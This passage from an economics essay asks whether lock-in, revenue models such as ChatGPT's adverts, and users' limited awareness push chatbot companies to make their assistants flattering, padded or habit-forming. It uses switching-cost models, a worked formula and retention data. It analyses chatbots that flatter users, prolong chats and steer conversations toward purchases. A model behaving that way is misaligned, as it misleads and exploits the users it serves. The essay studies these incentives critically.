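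There is also some direct evidence that market growth doesn't always stop companies from overcharging locked-in customers. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied toll-free 800 numbers in the United States, which businesses at first couldn't keep when they changed phone company. The market was growing rapidly, and the phone companies charged old and new customers the same prices. When a rule change let customers keep their numbers, AT&T and MCI cut their prices, especially on large contracts, where customers had probably been more locked in. So before the change, the gain from overcharging existing customers had outweighed the gain from attracting new ones. These were business customers comparing prices, though, and consumers choosing a chatbot may behave differently.

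A chatbot company may not have to treat all its users alike. It already gives them different versions whenever it runs an A/B test, and it could assign those versions by account age instead of at random. A newcomer can look up the price other people pay, but she can't easily find out how the chatbot talks to them in private.

The need to attract new users also deters a company only from what those users dislike, which may include heavy advertising but not flattery. A company that treated old and new users alike would then flatter everyone.

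What Klemperer calls the fat-cat effect complicates the view that lock-in strengthens the pressure. A company with many settled customers gains more from exploiting them than from winning new ones, so it competes less hard for newcomers, and smaller rivals tend to catch up. If flattery is mainly a way to win newcomers, the company with the most locked-in users has the least reason to use it. Small challengers would then flatter users to invest in market share, while the leader would harvest its existing users by adding adverts and prolonging chats.

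### Whether switching costs weaken competition at all

Economists disagree about the overall effect of switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer think they probably raise prices on the whole, but say the theory is inconclusive. Several of the older models assume either that products are identical apart from the switching cost or that customers never switch after buying.

Dubé and colleagues dropped both assumptions. In their simulations, prices first fell and then rose as switching costs grew. In one case, customers stayed with their current brand 77% of the time, and the average price was still lower than with no switching cost. Switching costs at the levels they estimated for juice and margarine lowered prices, and so did costs several times larger. But this result depended on companies looking ahead. When the simulated companies cared only about current profit, switching costs always raised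 prices, which fits Doctorow's complaint about impatient managers.

Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, proved a similar result for a wide range of customer tastes. In the model, two sellers compete for a buyer over infinitely many periods, and each knows whose customer she currently is. With a small switching cost, her current seller charges her a little more and the rival a little less. These changes roughly cancel out because she is almost equally likely to buy from either. But both sellers also cut their prices because winning her is now more valuable, so the average price falls. With a large switching cost, she usually stays and pays the higher price, so the average rises.

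The table shows solutions to Cabral's equations when tastes follow a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, and sellers value next period's profit half as much as this period's. Serving the consumer costs nothing, so a negative price means the rival pays her to switch.

| Switching cost | Current seller's price | Rival's price | Chance that she stays | Average price she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
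| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 0.85 | 65% | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.74 | −0.11 | 76% | 2.06 |
| 6 | 3.44 | −1.02 | 82% | 2.66 |

The sellers' patience makes a large difference. If they valued next period's profit at nine-tenths of this period's, the average price would stay below 2.00 until the switching cost reached about 22. Cabral concludes that switching costs increase competition in markets that are already competitive and reduce it in others. A market is competitive in this sense if its two sellers are closely matched or both care a great deal about the future. If one seller has a much better product, its customers mostly stay and pay the higher price, so even a small switching cost can hurt them.

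These results are good evidence that lock-in need not hurt customers, but they are less reassuring about chatbots. Customers gain in these models because sellers invest in winning them by cutting prices. If chatbot companies invest by flattering people instead, a small switching cost could still make them compete harder, but users would get more flattery rather than a lower price. The bottom rows of the table suggest that this is most likely when the rival wants to pay the customer to switch. A company with a free chatbot can't sensibly do that, so it has to offer her something else.

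If a new user wants accurate answers, competing for her will produce a better chatbot, and the favorable finding about orange juice will apply to chatbots too. But in her first week with a chatbot, she will find its accuracy much harder to judge than its charm.

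## The view that revenue and user awareness matter more than lock-in

People who hold the third view think that revenue and user awareness explain most of how a chatbot treats its users, and that lock-in matters less. Whether or not the man planning a bakery can easily leave his chatbot, the company gains from wasting his evening only if the evening brings in money, and it risks losing him only if he notices.

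### What an extra hour of chat earns

Suppose a user chats for an extra hour and gets 20 replies, each costing the company half a cent in computing. According to PPC Land, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view, when ChatGPT's adverts launched. The table shows what the company would earn from the hour if one reply in five carried an advert at that price, if the user had a flat subscription, or if the company charged 1 cent per reply.

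| How the company earns money | Extra revenue | Computing cost | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts, four shown | 24 cents | 10 cents | +14 cents |
| Adverts, but none suit the topic | 0 | 10 cents | −10 cents |
| Flat subscription | 0 | 10 cents | −10 cents |
| Charge per reply | 20 cents | 10 cents | +10 cents |

Only the price of the adverts is real, so the signs matter more than the amounts.

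Under a flat fee, a company earns the most in any one month from a subscriber who never logs in. Some people keep paying for subscriptions they have forgotten, but most who get nothing out of a chatbot will eventually cancel, so the company wants subscribers to use it enough to renew. Suppose three subscribers each pay $20 a month. The first never uses the chatbot and has an 80% chance of renewing each month, so the company can expect to make $100 from her in total. The second gets 600 replies a month, which cost the company $3, and has a 95% chance of renewing, so it can expect to make $340. The third gets 3,600 replies a month, which cost $18, and has a 97% chance of renewing, but the company can expect to make only $67 from her.

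A company with these customers would try to get the idle subscriber to chat regularly, perhaps by making the chatbot more charming, and would benefit if the heaviest user chatted less. This assumes that use causes renewal. If people both use a chatbot more and renew more because it helps them, a more charming chatbot may get the idle subscriber to chat without getting her to renew.

Companies that charge by use earn more from long chats, as companies that sell adverts do. Anderson and colleagues group usage-based charging with retention targets as an incentive that rewards continued interaction even when less would be better. But customers who pay by use see their bills go up, which gives them a reason to notice padding. OpenAI charges developers by use when they build its models into their own software.

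Free users who see no adverts bring in no revenue directly. Yet GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025, nine months before OpenAI announced adverts, so advertising revenue can't have been the immediate reason. OpenAI could still have gained from daily visits if regular users were more likely to subscribe, or if growth impressed investors. Relying on subscriptions alone would therefore probably not remove the pressure, because a subscription business has good reason to make chats habitual even if it has little reason to make them longer.

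### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of adverts and AI "unsettling" (Schneier on Security, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, 2026). On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would try the combination anyway. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers, that adverts will be clearly labelled, and that advertisers won't see conversations. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

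The adverts began on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) bars them from appearing near topics such as health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI thinks belong to people under 18. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day. This fits the table, since a company can afford to give away more chat when adverts help pay for it.

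The business grew quickly. American advertisers could soon reach logged-out users too, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. By 31 August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counted 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. That month OpenAI was also testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief put the annual rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, but EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this may have been a seasonal peak.

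Even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue is $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms* cites a projection that running OpenAI's models would cost $14.1 billion in 2026, or about $12 per weekly user. Paying customers and businesses probably account for much of that computing, so a free user probably costs less than the average. Still, many hours of free use must lose money, and OpenAI has little reason to prolong them for the sake of adverts.

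OpenAI has most to gain from prolonging conversations that lead to a sale. By August, advertisers in most campaigns were paying per click or bidding for outcomes rather than paying for views. OpenAI says that 20% of users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. Ten minutes spent comparing mattresses may earn much more than an hour spent consoling someone about her job, which may earn nothing. This gives OpenAI a reason to get people to bring it their shopping questions, and perhaps to steer other conversations towards things they could buy. Conversations without adverts can also earn money later, because OpenAI uses past chats to choose which adverts to show.

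Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would look for the cause, whereas one with adverts would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic argues that even adverts kept apart from the answers reward a company when people spend more time and return more often. OpenAI's promise covers time spent but not return visits. Its February announcement didn't repeat the promise, although it referred back to the January principles.

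Anthropic has kept Claude free of adverts and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. It promoted this in a Super Bowl campaign with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," as quoted in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Its argument therefore serves its commercial interests, and the company leaves itself room to change its mind. Declining adverts probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Stefano Pontoni, a marketing professor quoted by PYMNTS, estimates that Anthropic earns about 40 times as much per user as Google does from Gemini.

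Google shows adverts beside AI answers in its search engine, but it had kept them out of the Gemini app when OpenAI introduced them to ChatGPT. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans to add them to Gemini, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026). Three months later, Android Authority (2026) reported that Google was open to adding them.

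### When adverts discourage better answers

Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, model a monopoly that sells access to its content and shows adverts. Because it has no competitors, any change in its conduct comes from revenue rather than competition. They prove that the monopoly invests less in quality when adverts become more profitable.

A simplified example shows why. Say a keen user would pay $20 a month for a company's present chatbot and $30 for a better one, while casual users would pay nothing for either. If adverts are worth little, the company sells only to keen users, and improving the chatbot earns it another $10 a month from each. Once adverts are valuable enough, it offers everyone a free version with adverts. A keen user who would pay $5 a month to avoid the adverts then pays $5 for the version without them, whether or not the chatbot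 has improved, so the improvement earns nothing more from her.

A company can avoid some of this loss by giving free users a weaker service. The full model allows for that, and the result still holds. But the model assumes that serving another user costs nothing, which is wrong for chatbots, and that an advert earns the same however good the content is. Better answers might attract more shopping questions, in which case improving quality would raise advertising revenue. Ichihashi and colleagues note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon, in which all consumers are alike, makes the opposite prediction for companies with both kinds of revenue.

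### What users notice and what companies measure

In that model, users recognise quality and will pay for it. But people often can't tell how good a chatbot is for them, and the company may not know either.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take them away. Refilling a salad bowl would be safer. The host means well, but an empty bowl doesn't show what the guest wants.

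Their model gives each user two selves. The considered self has preferences that the authors treat as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, such as a post or a video. If an item hooks the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise, the considered self decides. Her expected benefit from a visit, and its expected length, are

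benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to her considered self, and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. The probability that her considered self still wants more after each item is q. The probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, called moreishness in the paper, is p. In each formula, the first fraction covers the part of the visit that she wants, and the second covers the time she stays after she would rather have left. If her expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit.

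The items could also be a chatbot's replies. In an example with W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.75, the replies start with no moreishness. The company can lengthen visits by holding the user's considered interest for longer, which raises q, or by making replies more moreish, which raises p.

| Change | Length of visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| More lasting interest (q = 0.80) | 5 | 2.5 |
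| More moreish (p = 0.50) | 5 | 1 |
| Still more lasting interest (q = 0.83) | 6 | 3 |
| Still more moreish (p = 0.67) | 6 | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell whether a change helps a user or wastes her time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company keeps whichever version lengthens visits and can vary only moreishness (the pull to keep going), it will stop exactly where she gets nothing out of the visit. This holds for any starting values at which she would visit. If the company goes any further, she quits altogether, so it sees use rise steadily and then drop to zero.

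Moreishness isn't always harmful. In another of their examples, it comes with greater enjoyment, as it might if a chatbot's warmth made its replies nicer to read and the chat harder to leave. With the numbers above and one plausible link between moreishness and enjoyment, her benefit rises from 2 to 3 as visits lengthen from 4 replies to 5. If the company keeps making the chatbot more moreish, visits reach about 9 replies and her benefit falls to zero.

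The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. Removing adverts or protecting the platform from rivals wouldn't correct its mistakes, though adverts could make them worse. To correct them, the platform would need evidence other than the length of visits, such as users' later answers about whether they were glad they spent the time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of such data could help.

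The same problem affects how OpenAI judges its adverts. In March it reported that few people dismissed them and that its measures of consumer trust hadn't changed. Few dismissals could mean that people find the adverts useful, or that they ignore them. The trust measures are better evidence, but they might miss a bias that users couldn't see. Schneier on Security points out that a traveller can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommended an airline because it suited her or because the airline had paid. Labels help users recognise adverts, but users still have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the adverts don't influence the answers.

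Users in the model can't stop in the middle of a visit, but they know this about themselves, so they can predict how visits will go and stay away. Real users are often less self-aware. If p is really 0.75 but a user thinks it is 0.50, she expects a benefit of 1 and gets −1. She may keep making that mistake as long as she blames herself or the topic, rather than the chatbot, for the late night. A rival that wastes less of her time can't win her over by saying so if she doesn't know her current chatbot is wasting it.

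The best argument for putting awareness ahead of lock-in is that easier switching helps only with faults that people notice. Someone who mistakes flattery for a fair opinion has no reason to leave, whether leaving would take ten seconds or mean losing two years of stored conversations.

### Whether lock-in decides how a company earns its money

Lock-in may, however, affect which ways of earning money companies will risk. Adverts annoy people, so they are profitable only if few users leave because of them. At $2.50 a year for each weekly user, adverts shown to 96 people bring in $240, the same as one subscriber paying $20 a month for a year. Before costs, OpenAI would lose money on adverts if they drove away more than one such subscriber for every 96 users shown them.

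Some of the companies' decisions fit this view. PPC Land reports that OpenAI stopped all work on ChatGPT's adverts in December 2025, when Altman declared an internal "code red". Google put adverts into its search engine, which people have had two decades to get into the habit of using, and held them back from the Gemini app, which had fewer users than ChatGPT.

Hassabis suggested that OpenAI might have added adverts because it needed the revenue. A company that needs money may do so even if its users can leave, and OpenAI did announce the adverts only six weeks after the code red. According to Search Engine Journal, he also said that search suits adverts better because Google already knows what the user is looking for. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 900 million in the spring to 1.2 billion in October while the adverts spread, but that could mean either that people were locked in or that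 they didn't mind them.

Lock-in probably does make it safer for a company to introduce adverts, because adverts are one of the few changes that every user can see. This can indirectly encourage flattery, since a company that earns money from users' questions has more reason to make them enjoy asking, including in ways they don't notice.

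## A small model of where the three views part

The three views disagree about the size and sign of a few quantities, and a short formula helps to keep those quantities apart. The formula here is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named. A company is deciding whether to make its chatbot slightly more flattering, or slightly harder to put down, for a month. Its expected gain from one current user is

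gain = T + S(1 − S) × a × V + K

T is what the company earns from her extra time that month, after computing costs. S is the chance she stays for another month, and S(1 − S) measures how likely she is to be a marginal user. a is how much the tuning changes her wish to stay, and V is what the company earns in future from a user it keeps. K is the value of any switching cost the tuning creates. The pressure to tune is stronger when the gain is larger.

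Zhang and colleagues split the decision to show an advert in much the same way, into what the advert earns now and how it affects the user's later value. T and a need separate terms because one change can raise T and lower a, as addictiveness does in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

People who think lock-in weakens the pressure focus on S(1 − S), which shrinks when users are hard to move. Those who think it strengthens the pressure focus on V and K, or on cases where a is negative. Those who put revenue and awareness first think T and a matter most.

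### Fewer marginal users, longer stays

The model needs a rule that links a user's wish to stay, w, to her probability of staying, S. A common choice is the logistic curve, S = 1/(1 + e^−w), which Zhang and colleagues use for whether someone reads a chatbot's reply or goes elsewhere. The probability of staying is 50% when w is 0, 80% when w is 1.4, and 98% when w is 3.9. Switching costs are part of w, so adding a switching cost of 2.5 on this scale would raise a user's probability of staying from 80% to 98%.

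The slope of that curve is S(1 − S). If the tuning raises w by 0.1, about 16 more users stay out of 1,000 who each had an 80% chance of staying, but only about 2 more stay out of 1,000 who each had a 98% chance.

But each user the company keeps is worth more when retention is higher, because that user stays longer. Suppose the company makes $5 a month from each user. A user it keeps this month brings in $5 now, $5 next month with probability S, and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − S). That is $25 when S is 80% and $250 when S is 98%. Multiplying by S(1 − S) gives 5S, or $4.00 and $4.90. With a = 0.1, the company gains 40 cents per user at 80% and 49 cents at 98%, so the longer stays slightly more than make up for the smaller number of marginal users.

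In this calculation, a dollar years from now is worth as much as a dollar today, and a user with a 98% chance of staying each month stays for 50 months on average. If the company values each month's profit 5% less than the previous month's, V becomes 5/(1 − 0.95S), and the result reverses.

| Chance of staying each month | S(1 − S) | S(1 − S) × V, no discounting | S(1 − S) × V, 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
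| 50% | 0.25 | $2.50 | $2.38 |
| 80% | 0.16 | $4.00 | $3.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 | $4.50 | $3.10 |
| 98% | 0.02 | $4.90 | $1.42 |

With discounting, the figure peaks when S is about 82%, so more lock-in strengthens the pressure up to that point and weakens it beyond that.

A discount of 5% a month is steep, since it makes a dollar a year away worth 54 cents. But it can also account for the risk that something other than the user's choice ends the relationship, such as a new kind of assistant that makes the chatbot obsolete. Even a small discount reverses the undiscounted result, since moving users from 80% to 98% increases the figure only if the company discounts by less than about 0.5% a month, or 6% a year. It is hard to imagine a chatbot company being that patient, so on this term alone, strong lock-in probably weakens the pressure.

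Paying customers seem to be somewhere in the middle of the table. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments to estimate that the major providers in the United States keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year. If the chance of staying were the same every month, that would mean a monthly chance of between 87% and 94%. From the bottom of that range to the top, the figure rises from $4.35 to $4.70 without discounting and falls from $3.26 to $2.64 with discounting. So among subscribers, differences in lock-in of this size would only moderately strengthen or weaken the pressure.

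### Ties that outlast the tuning

So far in this model, a month of tuning has affected only that month's decision to stay. But a user who enjoyed being flattered may remain a little attached afterwards, and if she talked more, the chatbot now has more of her history. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that if she has confided in the chatbot, leaving it becomes a psychological loss as well as a practical one.

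Suppose the tuning leaves a lasting increase of b in her wish to stay. It raises her chance of staying in every later month, and its value to the company is

K = 5βb × S²(1 − S)/(1 − βS)²

where β is 0.95 if the company discounts by 5% a month and 1 if it doesn't. With b at 0.01, a tenth of the immediate effect, K is 11 cents for an 80% user and 19 cents for a 98% user under the 5% discount. Without discounting, it is 16 cents and $2.40. Lock-in increases K in both cases, because even a weak tie pays off repeatedly if the user stays for years.

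With the 5% discount, adding K to the immediate effect gives 44 cents at 80% and 33 cents at 98%, so lock-in still weakens the pressure overall. It would strengthen the pressure if the lasting part were more than about a fifth of the immediate effect. Stored history could plausibly be that durable. Fondness for flattery is less durable if the company has to keep flattering her to maintain it.

### When tuning repels users

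Some tuning lengthens each session but discourages people from starting new ones, as the rivals' addictive content does in Calvano and colleagues' Instagram example. For such tuning, T is positive and a is negative in the formula, so the middle term weakens the company's incentive to use it.

Suppose a chatbot pads its conversations so that each user spends an extra 1.5 hours a month on it. At the advertising prices in the earlier example, that extra time earns roughly 20 cents. The table shows the company's total gain per user, excluding K, if the padding raises the wish to stay by 0.1 and if the padding lowers it by 0.1.

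| Effect on wish to stay | Discount | Gain at 80% | Gain at 98% | Lock-in's effect on the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracts | None | 60 cents | 69 cents | Strengthens |
| Attracts | 5% a month | 53 cents | 34 cents | Weakens |
| Repels | None | −20 cents | −29 cents | Weakens |
| Repels | 5% a month | −13 cents | +6 cents | Strengthens |

In the last row, lock-in makes padding profitable, because hardly anyone leaves over it. When users might leave, the same padding costs the company 13 cents per user, so it keeps conversations short. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) finds a similar effect for organisations that buy AI, where switching costs make it less useful to monitor a supplier, and the supplier then has less reason to fix its product's faults.

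In the third row, lock-in makes a very patient company more careful, because it has more to lose by annoying someone who would otherwise have stayed for years. This is the long-term trust argument again, and it depends on the same unlikely degree of patience.

A flat subscription changes T because the extra hour and a half now costs the company 15 cents in computing and earns nothing. If users like the change and the company discounts by 5%, it gains 18 cents per user at 80% but loses about 1 cent at 98%. Lock-in removes the pressure here, so subscriptions are the best case for the view that lock-in helps.

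If nothing the company did could affect whether a user stayed, only T would be left. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that when a user's experience doesn't affect whether she stays and subscriptions add no value, the company shows whatever advert pays best on each reply. So the more complete the lock-in, the more the outcome depends on how the company earns its money.

### What the evidence has to settle

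Which row of the table describes real chatbots depends on four questions.

1. How many users are marginal? Retention gives only a rough answer, because the logistic curve is an assumption. Retention also can't separate lock-in from liking, though the company's incentive in the formula is the same either way.

2. Does tuning attract users or repel them? This may depend on how much of it there already is. In a blind comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic version when choosing which to use for a later task. That is consistent with companies having already tuned their chatbots to the level users like best. Near that level a is close to zero, and lock-in has little to act on except through K.

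3. Does the company earn money from extra time? ChatGPT's adverts bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user, or 21 cents a month before costs. With a monthly margin that small, raising an 80% user's wish to stay by 0.1 is worth less than 2 cents, compared with 40 cents at a $5 margin. Keeping a free user is therefore worth much only if she may later subscribe or start bringing the chatbot her shopping questions.

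4. How far ahead does the company look? Che, Sudhir and Seetharaman (2007), in *Bounded rationality in pricing under state-dependent demand*, examined prices of breakfast cereal and ketchup, which people tend to buy again once they have bought them. The prices fitted a model in which sellers looked only one period ahead, and even a model in which they didn't look ahead at all came reasonably close. A chatbot company that looked only one month ahead would value a kept user at $5. The middle term would then be 8 cents at 80% and 1 cent at 98%, too little to stop either company from padding conversations for 20 cents.

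The fourth question is important because, in every row of the table, whether lock-in weakens or strengthens the pressure depends on how patient the company is. Grocery sellers may be a poor guide to how patient chatbot companies are. Chatbot companies have spent heavily on users who don't yet pay, which suggests they take a longer view, although a company short of cash may not be able to continue that spending.

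### What the model leaves out

Most importantly, the model leaves out new users. If someone choosing her first chatbot is equally likely to pick either of two, S(1 − S) is 0.25 for that choice, however hard it will be for her to leave later. Even with the 5% discount, raising her wish to join by 0.1 is worth $1.81 if her chance of staying each month will be 98%, compared with 52 cents if it will be 80%.

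Lock-in therefore strengthens the pressure to tune for newcomers, whether or not the company offers discounts, if tuning attracts them. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as competition for future market power. In this example, if a company gives everyone the same chatbot, the effect of newcomers outweighs that of settled users once newcomers make up about 13% of its users. A company that can treat the two groups differently would flatter newcomers more and settled users less.

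Some newcomers are leaving a rival, and the company has to compensate them for their switching costs. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* argues that when these costs are low, they give sellers a short-term incentive to cut prices. Even an impatient company might therefore compete hard for a rival's users.

The model also gives every user the same chance of staying. If half the users had a 98% chance and half had a 62% chance, the average would still be 80%, but S(1 − S) × V with the 5% discount would average $2.14 rather than $3.33. Users in the model either stay or leave entirely, whereas real users can keep an account and take half their questions elsewhere. The model also leaves out how rivals might react, for example by matching the flattery.

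Finally, the formula has no term for what the user gains, so it gives the same result for flattery and better explanations if both raise her wish to stay by the same amount.

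## How locked in chatbot users are

Most Americans who start paying for a chatbot stop within a year. Egan and colleagues take this as one sign that switching is easy. But someone who cancels ChatGPT's paid plan can keep using the free version, so card payments, though good evidence of how long people keep a subscription, are much weaker evidence of how long they keep using a chatbot.

### What card payments show

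Egan and colleagues studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They kept only months with at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that they were seeing a person's main card, and this left 82 million people, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. About five in six of them paid OpenAI, and nearly all had plans costing $30 a month or less. OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions at the beginning of 2026.

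The first two columns of percentages below come from *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026). The other two, calculated from these, show the average monthly retention rate since the previous point among users who were still paying then.

| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic | Monthly chance of staying, OpenAI | Monthly chance of staying, Anthropic |
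|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | 65% | 77% | 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | 50% | 92% | 88% |
| 6 months | 55% | 40% | 95% | 93% |
| 12 months | 45% | 30% | 97% | 95% |

Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that Google kept just over 20% of its new customers for a year, while Netflix and Spotify kept about 70%.

A new OpenAI subscriber is about seven times as likely to cancel in the first month as in any one of months seven to twelve. This could mean that ChatGPT gradually locks people in, but the same pattern can also arise without any lock-in. Suppose that 65 of every 100 new subscribers have a 97% chance of staying each month, that the other 35 have a 40% chance, and that neither chance ever changes. After one, three, six and twelve months, 77%, 62%, 54% and 45% would still be paying, which is close to OpenAI's actual retention. In this example, the average chance of staying rises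 only because the people who were just trying ChatGPT out leave first.

People also switch when a better model comes out. Kitson reports that in the month OpenAI or Anthropic releases one, the share of its rival's customers who start paying it rises by about 25%, and the rise is still 23% a month later. If 4 in 100 of the rival's customers switched in an ordinary month, a 25% rise would make it 5 in 100, so most people stay with their provider even then.

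Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026. It released Claude 4.6 in February, but the new model may not explain all of the growth, because ChatGPT began showing adverts that same month and Anthropic was running a campaign about not having any.

Egan and colleagues also built a model of demand, partly to separate two reasons why someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. She may like AI a lot, or each chatbot may make the other more useful, as when she drafts with one and checks her work with the other. Data that follow the same people over time help to separate these reasons. They estimate that people differ a great deal in how much they value AI and much less in which company they want it from. The correlation between people's taste for OpenAI's products and for Anthropic's is 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, according to the Chinese technology site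 IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). The model also suggests that the services have become closer substitutes, so that having one makes a second less valuable. Many subscribers still pay for more than one, but fewer do as each company's chatbot becomes able to do more.

In these estimates, a provider that raised its price by 10%, for example from $20 to $22, would lose 46% of its demand. Under the textbook pricing rule, a company whose customers are this sensitive to price would make a margin of about 22% of the price, or $4.35 on a $20 plan. That is close to the $5 a month assumed in the model of a company's gain from tuning.

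These numbers probably depend heavily on the model's assumptions, because there have been few price changes to estimate them from. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes the economist Jason Furman, who points out that the $20 subscription price hasn't changed in three years while features and free versions have improved a lot. Furman attributes this to the ease of switching. That is reasonable, but companies that expected to lock people in would also charge little while signing them up, as in Farrell and Klemperer's two-year example.

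### Cancelling without leaving

Someone who stops paying for ChatGPT may switch to a rival, give up on chatbots, or use the free version. A user who moves to the free version keeps her stored conversations and her habit of opening the app. OpenAI loses $20 a month but can still show her adverts.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. Little more than a third of those who would change anything would switch to a competitor. The sample is small, the answers are hypothetical, and the researchers recruited mostly on Reddit and through professional networks. Still, the results suggest that much of the price sensitivity in card data comes from people deciding whether to pay for a plan at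 all.

In the same survey, free users of ChatGPT were about as satisfied as paying ones, with averages of 3.72 and 3.87 out of 5. OpenAI's paid plan therefore competes with its free one, so its subscriptions look less secure than its hold on users. But New England Public Media (2026) raises the possibility that a much more capable assistant would cost too much to run to be offered for free. Subscribers who cancelled would then lose something the free version couldn't replace.

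People can also stop using a chatbot without cancelling their subscription. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* draws on email receipts from a panel of Americans. Of those paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, about 6% were also paying for Claude. Six months later, roughly two-thirds of these dual subscribers still had both, 25% had only Claude and 5% had only ChatGPT. The two-thirds count as retained customers of both companies, though they may have been using one chatbot for nearly all their questions.

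### One main assistant and several others

Surveys can reach free users, who don't appear in card data. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users generally. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, recruited the respondents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The respondents are probably more comfortable online than most chatbot users.

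The table gives the results for the five best-known assistants. Copilot is Microsoft's, and the last column divides the fourth by the third.

| Assistant | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who make it their main one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
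| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

The shares for respondents' main assistant give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of about 4,100, which indicates a very concentrated market. Yet the figures for past-month use imply that at least 63% of respondents had used both ChatGPT and Gemini. So most ChatGPT users already know how to use its largest rival and have an account or an app for it, which means the effort of finding and learning another assistant isn't what keeps them with ChatGPT.

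Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task. The rest had the same main assistant for everything. People who divide their tasks often do so by what each chatbot is good at. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of people who use AI for coding, compared with 39% for ChatGPT, although only 7% of users make Claude their main assistant overall. A programmer might choose between the two every day for coding but never consider either for everyday questions.

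Ichihashi and Kim argue that competition makes services more addictive, but their argument depends on people dividing their attention between platforms. In Zou's sample, less than half of users clearly divide their attention this way. The others could move their attention quickly but mostly haven't.

### Why the measures disagree

The evidence on multihoming varies a lot. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that for most of the year, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT users visited a competitor, and that 9% of consumers pay for more than one service. Some of the gap between these figures and Zou's is due to timing, because Gemini in particular was growing fast. Some of it may come from what people count as use. A person who sees an AI answer in Google or taps an assistant on her phone may say she used Gemini last month, even if she never visited its website. People who answer surveys on Prolific are also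 more likely than most to experiment.

Estimates of how many people pay differ even more. Pew Research Center (2026) finds that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In Zou's survey, 86% of AI users had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 25% of those had a paid plan of their own. Together, these figures imply that about 11% of adults pay for ChatGPT themselves. In the card data, the figure is 2.4%. Zou's respondents are probably keener than average, while Faisal points out that the card data may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. Missing app-store purchases would also affect measured retention, because someone who switched from paying on the website to subscribing through her phone would appear to have left.

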